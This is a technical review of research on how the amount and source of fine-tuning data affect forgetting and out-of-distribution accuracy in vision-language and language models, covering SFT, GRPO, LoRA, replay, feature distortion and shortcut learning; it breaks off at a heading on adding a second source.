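The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Chen and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the solutions | A text-only model, mostly working from captions | Two larger vision-language models from the Qwen family |
| Questions | Photographs, scientific figures, some mathematics | Geometry, charts, tables and science diagrams |
| How they chose smaller sets | Highest perplexity | At random |
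| Largest run | 126,000 examples, 985 steps | 50,000 examples, about 1,170 steps |
| Scoring | Standard toolkit settings, answers cut at 800 tokens | A language model compares the final answer with the correct one |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before and after | 31.8 → 12.7 | 41.5 → 49.6 |

The number of update steps does not explain the disagreement, because the model that improved was trained for more steps. The starting model and batch size were the same, so they do not explain it either. The selection of high-perplexity solutions affects only the smaller set, so it cannot explain why training on 126,000 examples left the model so far below its starting accuracy.

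That leaves the solutions, the questions and the scoring. Yu and colleagues partly tested the effect of the solutions by replacing theirs with a dataset from other sources, and found larger losses on three general benchmarks, including MMBench. This fits the idea that solutions unlike the model's own do more harm, but the replacement also changed the questions, and the benchmarks measured general ability rather than mathematics.

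Chen and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that their dataset lowered scores under their test conditions, but weak evidence that more SFT data lowers reasoning ability in general. Testing the same fine-tuned models again with a much higher token limit would take little compute and show how much of the loss was due to the limit.

In the study by Yu and colleagues, models improved at mathematics but got worse at some other tasks. SFT lowered the scores of the three models they tested by 4 to 7 points on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over five general benchmarks also fell, from 69.3 to 67.4.

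### Reinforcement fine-tuning can peak and decline too

GRPO did better than SFT on the larger random subsets, but training with it for too long can also lower accuracy. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, the reward rose throughout, while accuracy on MathVerse and WeMath rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The reward checked only whether the final answer was correct and in the right format, so even a simple, accurate reward was a misleading measure of progress on other questions.

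Ailuro, Markov and colleagues (2026), in *More with Less*, tracked such changes across many tasks in a single run. They trained InternVL3.5-8B to interpret satellite and aerial images, using LoRA and a variant of GRPO that also trains a separate tool for outlining objects. Each step used 16 new examples, so 5,000 steps covered 80,000 examples. Every batch was a quarter multiple-choice questions, a quarter captions and a quarter outlining, with open questions and object detection making up the rest.

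The next table compares the base and final models on benchmarks that share no images or labels with the training data. The scores run from 0 to 100, but they measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. The second column gives the number of separate label sources for each kind of task.

| Task | Sources | Benchmark | Base | After 80,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | 19 | GEOBench-VLM | 24.0 | 55.7 |
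| Outlining objects | 13 | GeoSeg-Bench2 | 41.3 | 69.8 |
| Captions | 11 | GEOBench-VLM | 87.9 | 86.9 |
| Questions on images from several kinds of sensor | 5 | GEOBench-VLM | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Questions on very large images | 3 | XLRS-Bench | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| Questions on change over time | 2 | RSHR-Bench | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| Questions on change over time | 2 | VLRS-Bench | 27.4 | 23.0 |
| Questions that combine street and satellite views | 1 | UrBench | 49.8 | 51.9 |

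Tasks with three or more varied sources mostly kept improving. Captioning was the exception, probably because the base model was already close to the top of the scale. The street-view task, which had one source, gained little and stopped improving after 3,000 steps. On the two benchmarks for change over time, scores rose early but finished below the base model's. Ailuro and colleagues place this peak within the first 1,000 steps, or 16,000 examples. Their detailed results match this for RSHR-Bench but show the best VLRS-Bench score at 2,000 steps.

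They suggest that the model overfitted to the two closely related sources behind these questions. The detailed scores only partly support this. VLRS-Bench has eight question categories about change over time and six that need only one image. Averaging the scores for each group gives the following percentages.

| VLRS-Bench questions | Base | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change over time (8 categories) | 25.1 | 29.0 | 22.9 |
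| Single image (6 categories) | 30.4 | 28.4 | 23.2 |
| All | 27.4 | 28.8 | 23.0 |

Accuracy on questions about change over time peaked and then declined. Accuracy on single-image questions fell by 7 points overall, about three times the loss on questions about change over time, and this accounts for most of the final drop below the base model. A shortage of varied examples of change over time cannot easily explain the loss on single-image questions.

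Results on RSHR-Bench were similar. Accuracy on its basic perception questions, such as those about colour and shape, rose from 30.5% to 33.5% after 1,000 steps, then fell to 25.3%. On multiple-choice questions about detecting objects, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, although the model had become far better at detecting objects when asked to mark them. Guessing would score about 25%, so a score as low as 9% suggests that the way the model answered had changed. Training rewarded the model for calling its outlining tool whenever a task involved locating something, and the model may have begun calling it on questions that required a letter as the answer.

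Another unseen test also counts against the explanation. Accuracy on GEOBench-VLM's questions about changes between images rose from 37.9% to 46.2%.

The evidence that the number of sources matters is stronger across tasks than for this particular decline. Across seven kinds of task, gains had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the number of sources and 0.14 with the number of training examples, but with so few points neither correlation differs reliably from zero. Ailuro and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a 2B model, removing some of the sources for certain tasks while keeping the total number of examples and steps the same. Of the 11 scores that this should have affected, nine fell, one did not change and one rose. These 11 scores fell by an average of 2.6 points, while the other scores rose by an average of 1.0.

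These were single runs, and some scores changed a lot for no obvious reason. For example, removing sources for detection and outlining raised accuracy on general GEOBench-VLM questions from 33.4% to 41.8%. The researchers call the number of sources only a coarse proxy for diversity, since one source can be more varied than several similar ones. They also note that some tasks had more room to improve than others.

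The run does show that reinforcement fine-tuning with LoRA can leave a model performing worse than it did before training, even with a KL penalty and a low learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the vision-language model.

### Robot demonstrations

In robot control, more data almost always helped. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They trained the models on demonstrations from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with groups of ten tasks, and tested them on the same group they were trained on. The table shows success rates, in percent, for two of the models, $\pi_0$ and its successor $\pi_{0.5}$. Object positions vary in the Spatial group, and instructions vary in the Goal group.

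| Demonstrations | $\pi_0$, Spatial | $\pi_{0.5}$, Spatial | $\pi_0$, Goal | $\pi_{0.5}$, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 29.8 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 49.0 | 8.5 | 41.2 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 22.0 | 47.5 |
| 25 | 35.8 | 75.0 | 21.5 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 63.0 | 94.2 | 42.8 | 73.8 |
| All (about 430) | 97.7 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 98.0 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, only two scores in the study fell when the amount of data increased. The drops were 0.5 and 1.5 points, small enough to be due to chance with 400 attempts per test.

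Part of the reason is that the smallest sets left out most of the tested tasks. Each demonstration count is the total for a group of ten tasks, so a model trained on five demonstrations had seen none for at least half of the tasks. Adding data therefore added new tasks as well as more examples of the tasks already included. The reporting method would also hide some declines. Runs at the smaller sizes lasted six to eight epochs, and Chand and Villa Floran report the best result from any point in each run, so if a model peaked early and then got worse, only its peak would be reported.

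Their tests do not cover other environments, real robots or general ability. The results show that models learn the demonstrated tasks better with more demonstrations, but do not show what the models lost during training.

### Synthetic training images

Developers often enlarge a small dataset with synthetic images, which cost little and come with exact labels. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (Yun, Uyehara and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps models describe cowpea plots seen from a drone. Given an image, the model fills in a structured file with the plants' age, number and positions, the angle of the sun and the chlorophyll content of the leaves. A simulator can then rebuild the plot from the file.

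Two models were fine-tuned with LoRA for five epochs on roughly 1,800 simulated images, then tested on other simulated plots and on real ones. In both tests, the prompt included three solved examples of the same kind as the test image. The table shows the average error before and after fine-tuning and the number of measures that improved.

| | Gemma 4 31B, simulated | Gemma 4 31B, real | Qwen3.5 27B, simulated | Qwen3.5 27B, real |
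|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of plants (days) | 11.4 → 10.4 | 8.7 → 10.8 | 14.4 → 26.7 | 9.3 → 22.2 |
| Number of plants | 10.0 → 9.1 | 2.7 → 2.8 | 16.0 → 9.7 | 3.0 → 2.9 |
| Chlorophyll (µg/cm²) | 5.2 → 4.3 | 11.8 → 19.0 | 5.9 → 6.5 | 10.9 → 37.6 |
| Measures that improved, of 15 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Gemma improved on simulated plots but got worse on real ones. Qwen got worse on most measures in both tests. Its simulated test images came from the same simulator as its training images, so a mismatch between the two cannot explain its decline on the simulated test. Yun and colleagues suspect overfitting and damage to abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

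The study compares fine-tuning with no fine-tuning and does not vary the number of images, so it can't show whether 10,000 simulated plots would do more harm than 1,800. It does show that a few examples in the prompt can help much more when they match the target data. Without fine-tuning, Gemma's average percentage error on real plots was 45.4% with three simulated examples in the prompt and 19.4% with three real ones.

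### Whether the test matches the training data

Sorting these results by the source of the test questions removes much of the apparent conflict. The table counts a test as matching if it is in-distribution.

| Study and test | Match | Change in fine-tuning examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chand and Villa Floran, $\pi_{0.5}$ on Spatial tasks | Yes | 5 → 50 | 29.8 → 94.2 |
| Ailuro and colleagues, multiple-choice questions on disaster images | Yes | 0 → 80,000 | 25.6 → 33.0 |
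| Yun and colleagues, Gemma on simulated plots | Yes | 0 → about 1,800 | 12 of 15 measures better |
| Yun and colleagues, Qwen on simulated plots | Yes | 0 → about 1,800 | 4 of 15 measures better |
| Yu and colleagues, mathematics, 3B model | No, but similar questions | 0 → 50,000 | 41.5 → 49.6 |
| Ailuro and colleagues, GEOBench-VLM questions | No | 0 → 80,000 | 39.4 → 50.3 |
| Ailuro and colleagues, VLRS-Bench | No | 32,000 → 80,000 | 28.8 → 23.0 |
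| Chen and colleagues, mathematics and logic, 3B model | No | 25,000 → 126,000 | 21.6 → 12.7 |
| Yun and colleagues, Gemma on real plots | No | 0 → about 1,800 | 1 of 15 measures better |

Fine-tuning usually helped when the test matched the training data, and the one clear failure came from comparing a single amount of data with none. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet questions kept rising as the number of ImageNet training examples grew to 1.28 million. None of these studies shows that a larger random sample from one source lowers accuracy on new examples from that source.

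The GEOBench-VLM and VLRS-Bench scores come from the same model and training run, yet one rose by 11 points and the other ended below its starting value. A mismatch between the training task and the test can therefore lower accuracy, but doesn't always. Even a small mismatch may be enough, since the decline that Weng and colleagues saw was on tests close to the training task.

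## Explanations in the model: drift, limited capacity and damaged features

A fine-tuned model differs from its base model only in its weights, so every loss described so far must come from how those weights changed. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Small changes may add up over a long run, or random noise in the updates may gradually weaken abilities. The model may run out of capacity, fine-tuning may distort the features it computes from its input, and long pretraining may make it easier to damage. These explanations imply different effects of data volume. Most of the experiments behind them used text-only models, many of them very small.

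### Drift: more data usually means more updates

The simplest explanation is that the weights drift. Each update step moves them to lower the loss on new examples, and ordinary SFT includes no check on how this affects older tasks. A larger dataset usually means more steps, so the weights move more without that check.

A short derivation shows when a step does harm. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the new task's loss, which lists how steeply that loss rises with each weight, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the same for an old task. One step of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. For a small enough step, the change in the old task's loss is its gradient times the change in the weights:

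$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and $g_{\text{new}} = (3, 1)$. If $g_{\text{old}} = (2, 1)$, the gradients are roughly aligned. Their inner product is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 7$, and the old loss falls by 0.07. If $g_{\text{old}} = (-2, 1)$, the inner product is $-5$ and the old loss rises by 0.05. The update is the same in both cases, but in the second it moves the first weight in the direction that raises the old loss.

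If the gradients conflicted equally at every step, forgetting would grow in proportion to the number of steps. But gradients usually shrink as the model fits its training data, so forgetting should grow more slowly over time, as it does in the fitted scaling laws. This account gives no reason to expect more harm from 10,000 distinct examples than from 1,000 examples repeated ten times, unless their gradients differ.

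There is some evidence from CLIP that extra training steps can do harm even without new data. Nam and colleagues found that extra steps lowered CLIP's accuracy on shifted images. Their shortest ImageNet run, 10,000 steps of 256 images, already covered the whole training set about twice, so the longer runs only repeated the same images.

### A limit on forgetting per step

The first-order estimate requires the old task's gradient, which developers seldom have. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive a limit that needs only the current training loss. If $\ell$ is the loss on the current mini-batch, then one step raises the old loss by at most

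$$C_1\, \eta \sqrt{\ell} + C_2\, \eta^2\, \ell,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants for a given network and training run. The proof first limits the change in the old loss by the length of the step, which is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. It then limits the gradient by the loss. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answers, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions, keeps that gap below a constant times $\sqrt{\ell}$. By the leading term, a batch with a loss of 4 can cause twice as much forgetting as a batch with a loss of 1.

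The limit contains no inner product, so it doesn't distinguish helpful movement from harmful movement. The proof also shows that the constants exist without giving their values, so we can use the formula to compare steps but not to calculate how much the model forgets.

Prashant and colleagues turned it into a learning-rate schedule, FINCH, which sets $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The rate is low at the start, when the loss is high, and rises as the model learns. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, trained on facts about invented authors. The last column is the average change on four general benchmarks, in percentage points.

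| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| SFT at a low learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |

Over six combinations of model and task, the average benchmark losses added up to 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH.

The schedule clearly works in these tests, but the proof may not explain why. It assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a high loss does not necessarily produce a longer step. FINCH may help mainly by keeping the learning rate low while the model makes its first, largest adjustments.

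The limit does suggest that distinct examples could do more damage per step than repeated ones, because they tend to keep the training loss higher over the same number of steps.

### From one step to a whole run

First-order estimates are unreliable when added up over a long run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned text-only models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using LoRA and plain gradient descent on small batches. Most runs lasted 40 steps. For each of 64 facts the model was supposed to keep, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its closest rival. They counted a fact as forgotten when its margin fell below zero.

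They nudged the weights at several points in a trial run, recorded how the margins changed and used this to predict the effect of other small nudges. At the standard learning rate, the predictions correlated with the measured changes at 0.974 to 0.998. Yet five predictions of forgetting, all based on the same measurements, failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than the largest one they had checked.

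The measurements could still give an upper bound on the probability of forgetting for some facts. Su and Zhang compared $a$, a fact's distance from the danger zone, with $R$, a measure of how much the fact's response to nudges changed during the run. A bound that ignored $R$ failed in 14 of 112 conditions, always on facts with $R$ at least as large as $a$. The bound that included $R$ never failed, but it covers only facts with $R$ smaller than $a$. They noticed this pattern after seeing the results, then tested it in two preregistered studies with 43 new conditions, and the bound that included $R$ held in all of them.

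Under Adam, responses stopped being proportional to the size of the nudge after about ten steps. Developers fine-tune most large models with Adam or a close variant, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. The inner product explains why a single step can do harm, but multiplying it by the number of steps won't predict the effect of a large dataset.

### Fast suppression and slow decay

Drift also has two components that grow at different speeds. Each mini-batch is a random sample, so its gradient combines a steady push, shared by all batches, with noise that differs between batches. According to *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, the steady push causes the quick loss of a behaviour, and the noise causes the much later loss of the underlying ability.

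Under Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. After $t$ steps, a steady push has moved the weight by about $\eta t$. Random steps partly cancel, so noise has moved it by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{push}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

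Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes the push ten times slower and the noise a hundred times slower.

The researchers tested this on the small transformers that had stopped using some rules of an artificial grammar but could still interpret them. They repeated the fine-tuning at three learning rates. The curves for use of the missing rules coincided when plotted against $\eta t$, and the curves for the model's internal representation of them coincided when plotted against $\eta^2 t$. They also changed the loss so that tokens the model had already made very unlikely no longer contributed to it. This removed most of the pressure to make those tokens even less likely, but the representations decayed on the same schedule. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights slowed or prevented the decay but did not change the early suppression of the rules' use.

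They found a similar pattern in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. When they reintroduced French before the deterioration, the model recovered it immediately, but when they did so after it, relearning was much slower. In two larger models for writing code, they saw the same separation only in some cases.

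A short fine-tuning run should therefore mostly mask abilities, while a long one should also destroy them. The benchmark score may not show the change from masking to destruction, because an ability the model has stopped using already scores zero.

This account also fits Marek and colleagues' finding that lower learning rates reduced forgetting up to a point, even though training took proportionally more steps. If $\eta t$ stays fixed at $c$, the push moves the weights equally far at every learning rate. The noise moves them by $\eta\sqrt{t} = \sqrt{\eta c}$, which shrinks as the rate falls. Forgetting should therefore decline and then level off at the amount caused by the push. Marek and colleagues did not measure the two components separately, so this is only a possible reading of their result.

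The formulas include the number of steps and the learning rate, but not the number of distinct examples. The experiments can't confirm that this number is irrelevant, because every batch consisted of newly generated sequences. The fine-tuning data was also a narrower selection from the pretraining data, rather than data from a new visual task or an unfamiliar kind of image.

### Limited capacity

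A network can store only a finite amount of information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for transformers. If pretraining has nearly filled that capacity, the model can store new information only by losing some of the old. Under this explanation, distinct examples matter because they carry new information, while repeats of an example the model has already learned add none.

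Marek and colleagues tested how much a small model can hold by training models with 6 million parameters on different proportions of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving. No proportion gave a low loss in both languages. The best combinations form a lower bound on forgetting. For a given Spanish loss, no fine-tuning method should be able to reach a lower English loss than this bound. The bound is a curve measured for one model size, and there is no general formula for it.

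They then fine-tuned two models of this size on Spanish while penalising changes to their predictions on older text. The model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. In further runs, strong penalties kept small or heavily pretrained models from reaching the target loss in Spanish within 100 epochs. With weak penalties, they all reached it but forgot severely.

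A rough calculation suggests that limited capacity is seldom the main problem for large vision-language models. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the 7.6-billion-parameter language model in LLaVA-OneVision could hold 15 to 30 billion bits. If each of 100,000 fine-tuning answers added 100 bits of new information, together they would take up 10 million bits, less than 0.1% of that capacity. Even a full model would have to lose very little to make room for them, so limited capacity is a poor explanation for a drop of more than 20 points on general benchmarks. Small models with very long pretraining are more likely to run out of capacity.

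The same paper's replay experiments provide a more direct test. During fine-tuning, Marek and colleagues minimised

$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda K,$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence between the base model's predictions and the current model's on a sample of text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The base model can write the sample itself, so nobody needs its original training data. If a model can learn the new task this way without forgetting, lack of room can't have caused the forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning.

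That is what happened in most of their tests. A 2-million-parameter model learned four simple digit tasks one after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed, but with self-generated replay it forgot nothing. The largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a text-only assistant, and about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the token that marks the start of a text, the model produced passages resembling its pretraining data. Penalising changes in its predictions on these passages almost eliminated forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge.

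The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining data. But training the model to reproduce that text token by token caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this forces the model to learn another unfamiliar kind of text, whereas the penalty only keeps its predictions from changing.

Replay also made it possible to use high learning rates without much forgetting. This counts against the crudest version of the drift account, in which distance from the base model is harmful in itself. The harm seems to depend on whether the movement changes the old outputs. Most of these models had no more than 46 million parameters, and none processed images.

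### Damaged features

Another explanation is that fine-tuning damages the features, the vectors that a network computes from its input. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared full fine-tuning of image classifiers with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer, the head. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images from the same source as the training data (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on ten shifted test sets (59.3% against 66.2%).

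Their theory makes three assumptions. The pretrained features are good, the shifted inputs vary in ways that the training inputs don't, and the head starts from random or zero weights. A small example with invented numbers shows how the damage occurs. An input has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the network predicts

$$v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pretrained feature weights and $v$ is the head. The correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. A head of $v = 2$ would therefore be right for every input.

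Suppose $x_2 = 0$ in all the training examples. Linear probing finds $v = 2$ and generalises perfectly. Fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, but $b_2$ receives no gradient. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The fine-tuned model correctly predicts 2 for the input (1, 0), but predicts 1.25 instead of 2 for (0, 1).

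Stopping early doesn't help, because $v$ rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for linear networks and tested it on real networks. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on that data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

More data of the same kind would not help either. In the example, a million more inputs with $x_2 = 0$ would leave the prediction for (0, 1) at 1.25, but training on some inputs with $x_2 \neq 0$ would correct it. The theory concerns what the training data covers, and the number of examples has no special role in it.

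To test the mechanism, Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for images like those in training and 0.0167 for shifted ones, a small difference in the predicted direction. They also tried LP-FT, which trains the head first and then the whole network. It moved the features only about a twentieth as far and gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of test, with 85.7% on data like the training set and 68.9% on shifted data.

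### Why CLIP doesn't fit the theory

Nam and colleagues repeated these tests on CLIP vision transformers. CLIP's text encoder can supply a good head without any training. The table shows the accuracy of one medium-sized model, ViT-B/16. Each score under distribution shift is an average over four test sets.

| Method | Photographs (trained on) | Shifted: drawings, paintings and others | ImageNet (trained on) | Shifted versions of ImageNet |
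|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 86.0 | 47.5 | 78.6 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning, head from the text encoder | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning, head starting at zero | 87.7 | 53.0 | 83.1 | 55.6 |
| LP-FT | 86.7 | 46.0 | 82.1 | 53.3 |

Fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images at least as far as those of familiar ones, and further when the training images were photographs. LP-FT reduced this movement but had the lowest accuracy under shift, so moving the features less did not make the model more robust.

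Kumar and colleagues had also used ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and found the opposite. On the same four shifted sets, linear probing averaged 58.1% and fine-tuning 48.1%. Since the architecture was the same, the disagreement probably comes from the details of training, and neither result can be assumed to hold for CLIP in general.

Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the connection between the image encoder and the text encoder. They encoded random strings of tokens and measured how much fine-tuning changed the inner products between the resulting text vectors and image vectors. The larger the average squared change, the more accuracy the model tended to lose under distribution shift. Their method, Lipsum-FT, penalises this change during fine-tuning. With it, accuracy on sketches was 56.2%, almost as high as before fine-tuning, and accuracy on photographs was 89.0%, slightly higher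 than with ordinary fine-tuning.

This version is easier to apply to generative models. These models normally keep their pretrained output layer during fine-tuning, so Kumar and colleagues' assumption of an untrained head doesn't hold. But their image encoder can still become mismatched with their language model. That may have happened in the LLaVA-NeXT run where only the encoder and projector were updated and general scores fell sharply.

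### Fragile starting points

The same update may also do more damage to some base models than to others. After pretraining, the gradient on the old data is close to zero, and so is the first-order estimate. The next term in the approximation then matters more. If the weights move a distance $\delta$ in some direction, it is

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, h\, \delta^2,$$

where $h$ is the curvature, or how sharply the old loss bends upwards in that direction. Doubling the distance quadruples the damage, and so does quadrupling the curvature.

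Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights. They took small text-only models trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to their weights. The more tokens a model had seen, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. Base models improved with pretraining, but past a certain point the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

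The noise experiment helps distinguish fragility from limited capacity. Noise contains nothing for the model to store, so new information can't have displaced the old. Fragility and limited capacity may still be related, since a model that stores more knowledge in the same number of weights could be easier to disturb.

Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a text-only model, on LLaVA's visual instructions. With more pretraining, the vision-language models scored higher on visual tasks but lost more on several text benchmarks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the fine-tuned models scored worse when pretraining went beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens. The researchers saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and they don't know whether it would appear with more pretraining.

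A lower learning rate can compensate for the extra sensitivity, but it may also leave the model worse at the target task. Whether longer pretraining helps therefore depends on how quickly the best learning rate for the new task falls as pretraining continues.

*Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence on curvature from Llama 2 7B, another text-only model. Across three fine-tuned versions, those with a more sharply curved loss also scored lower on general knowledge. Three models are too few to establish a relation, so the researchers also changed the curvature using sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at the worst point near the current weights and so favours flatter regions. The model's average general score was 51.9% before training on a set of science and logic problems. It fell to 45.2% after ordinary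 training but was 52.2% after training with sharpness-aware minimisation.

Each sharpness-aware update takes about twice as much compute, so Li, Fang and colleagues trained that run for one epoch and the ordinary run for two. Part of the benefit may come from making half as many updates.

### Separating examples, steps and learning rate

Only the capacity explanation is about the amount of fine-tuning data itself. Drift and slow decay depend on the number of steps and the learning rate, and feature distortion depends on which inputs the data covers. Fragility depends on the amount of pretraining data and affects how much harm a given change does.

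An experiment on one vision-language model could distinguish most of these explanations. The design below assumes a batch size of 100 and a constant learning rate within each run. The last two columns show the expected progress of fast suppression and slow decay, relative to run A.

| Run | Distinct examples | Steps | Learning rate | Fast suppression, $\eta t$ | Slow decay, $\eta^2 t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
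| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | $\eta$ | 1 | 1 |
| B | 100,000 | 1,000 | $\eta$ | 1 | 1 |
| C | 100,000 | 10,000 | $\eta$ | 10 | 10 |
| D | 100,000 | 10,000 | $\eta/10$ | 1 | 0.1 |

If capacity is the limit, B should forget more than A. If only steps and learning rate matter, A and B should forget about equally, and C should forget more than either. B and D should change their answering habits about equally, but D should keep more of the underlying abilities. To detect that difference, researchers would have to score answers in several formats and measure how quickly each model relearns what it lost.

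Two additions would test the other explanations. Drawing B's examples from several image sources would test whether coverage matters. Repeating the runs from an earlier pretraining checkpoint would test fragility, but this requires a model with released intermediate checkpoints, such as OLMo.

A weakness of the comparison between A and B is that A trains on every example 100 times and will probably memorise them. Its gradients would then shrink and change direction, and its weights might move less than B's. Researchers should therefore record how far the weights move in both runs. If B forgets more even when the distances match, distance can't explain the difference, and the extra examples become the more likely cause.

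## Explanations in the data: narrow sources, shortcuts and unfamiliar answers

Two fine-tuning sets of the same size can damage a model to very different degrees, even if it trains on them for the same number of steps. According to the explanations in this section, the damage comes from what the examples contain. Data volume can still matter, because a larger dataset usually contains more of whatever causes the damage. But if these explanations are right, choosing better examples should reduce the damage without shrinking the dataset.

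### Narrow sources and shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data but fails elsewhere. If every example comes from one narrow source, the shortcut and the intended rule may fit all of them equally well. More examples from that source then can't separate the two rules. In-distribution accuracy should rise with data volume while accuracy on shifted inputs stays flat or falls.

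Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* with three simple visual puzzles. In the first, the model adds two handwritten numbers. In the second, it reads a row of handwritten zeros and ones and gives their XOR, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. In the third, it decides whether all objects of the same shape also have the same colour. The prompt always states the rule.

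They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B for up to five epochs on 10,000 images per puzzle. Every training image had three objects (or two three-digit numbers), and the tests also used five and seven. One set of models learned to give the puzzle's answer, and another learned only to name what was in the image, such as the digits in order. The table shows percent accuracy at the trained skill before and after fine-tuning.

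| Puzzle | Trained to give | 3 objects | 5 objects | 7 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The answer | 26.99 → 79.65 | 6.95 → 2.53 | 1.85 → 1.35 |
| Addition | The digits | 54.49 → 86.46 | 57.76 → 68.32 | 52.06 → 53.07 |
| XOR | The answer | 71.73 → 99.83 | 49.51 → 46.55 | 50.05 → 51.95 |
| XOR | The digits | 97.10 → 99.80 | 64.50 → 88.39 | 48.76 → 74.90 |
| Shapes and colours | The answer | 65.05 → 99.97 | 62.11 → 64.28 | 66.60 → 57.76 |
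| Shapes and colours | The objects | 91.49 → 99.97 | 72.97 → 96.50 | 62.43 → 85.75 |

The XOR puzzle shows why more data from the same source would not have helped. Three binary digits form only eight patterns, so 10,000 images contain each pattern about 1,250 times. Another 10,000 would add new handwriting but no new patterns. A model that ignored everything after the third digit would get every training example right and about half of the longer rows. The tuned model scores close to 50% on longer rows, though guessing would produce the same result.

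Training the model to name the objects improved accuracy at every length. Chen, Vergari and Zhao suggest that the features needed for recognition change less between datasets than those needed for reasoning. The labels may also matter, because an XOR answer gives the model only one bit of information about the image, which many wrong rules could also produce, whereas a list of digits is right only if the model has read every one. When a small program applied the XOR rule to the digits the tuned model had read, accuracy was 90.54% for five digits and 83.77% for seven.

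The comparison between answers before and after tuning isn't entirely fair, because the base model's prompt included five solved examples and the tuned model's included none. The training set's size was also fixed, so the experiment does not show whether a shortcut grows stronger with more data.

A second model, InternVL3.5-8B, had more mixed results. After it was trained on answers for three objects, its accuracy on the shape puzzle rose from 78.70% to 95.30% with five objects and from 51.90% to 97.67% with seven. It also improved at longer additions, but stayed near 50% on XOR. Evidently, a model trained on narrow data can learn a shortcut but won't necessarily do so.

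### Adding a second source

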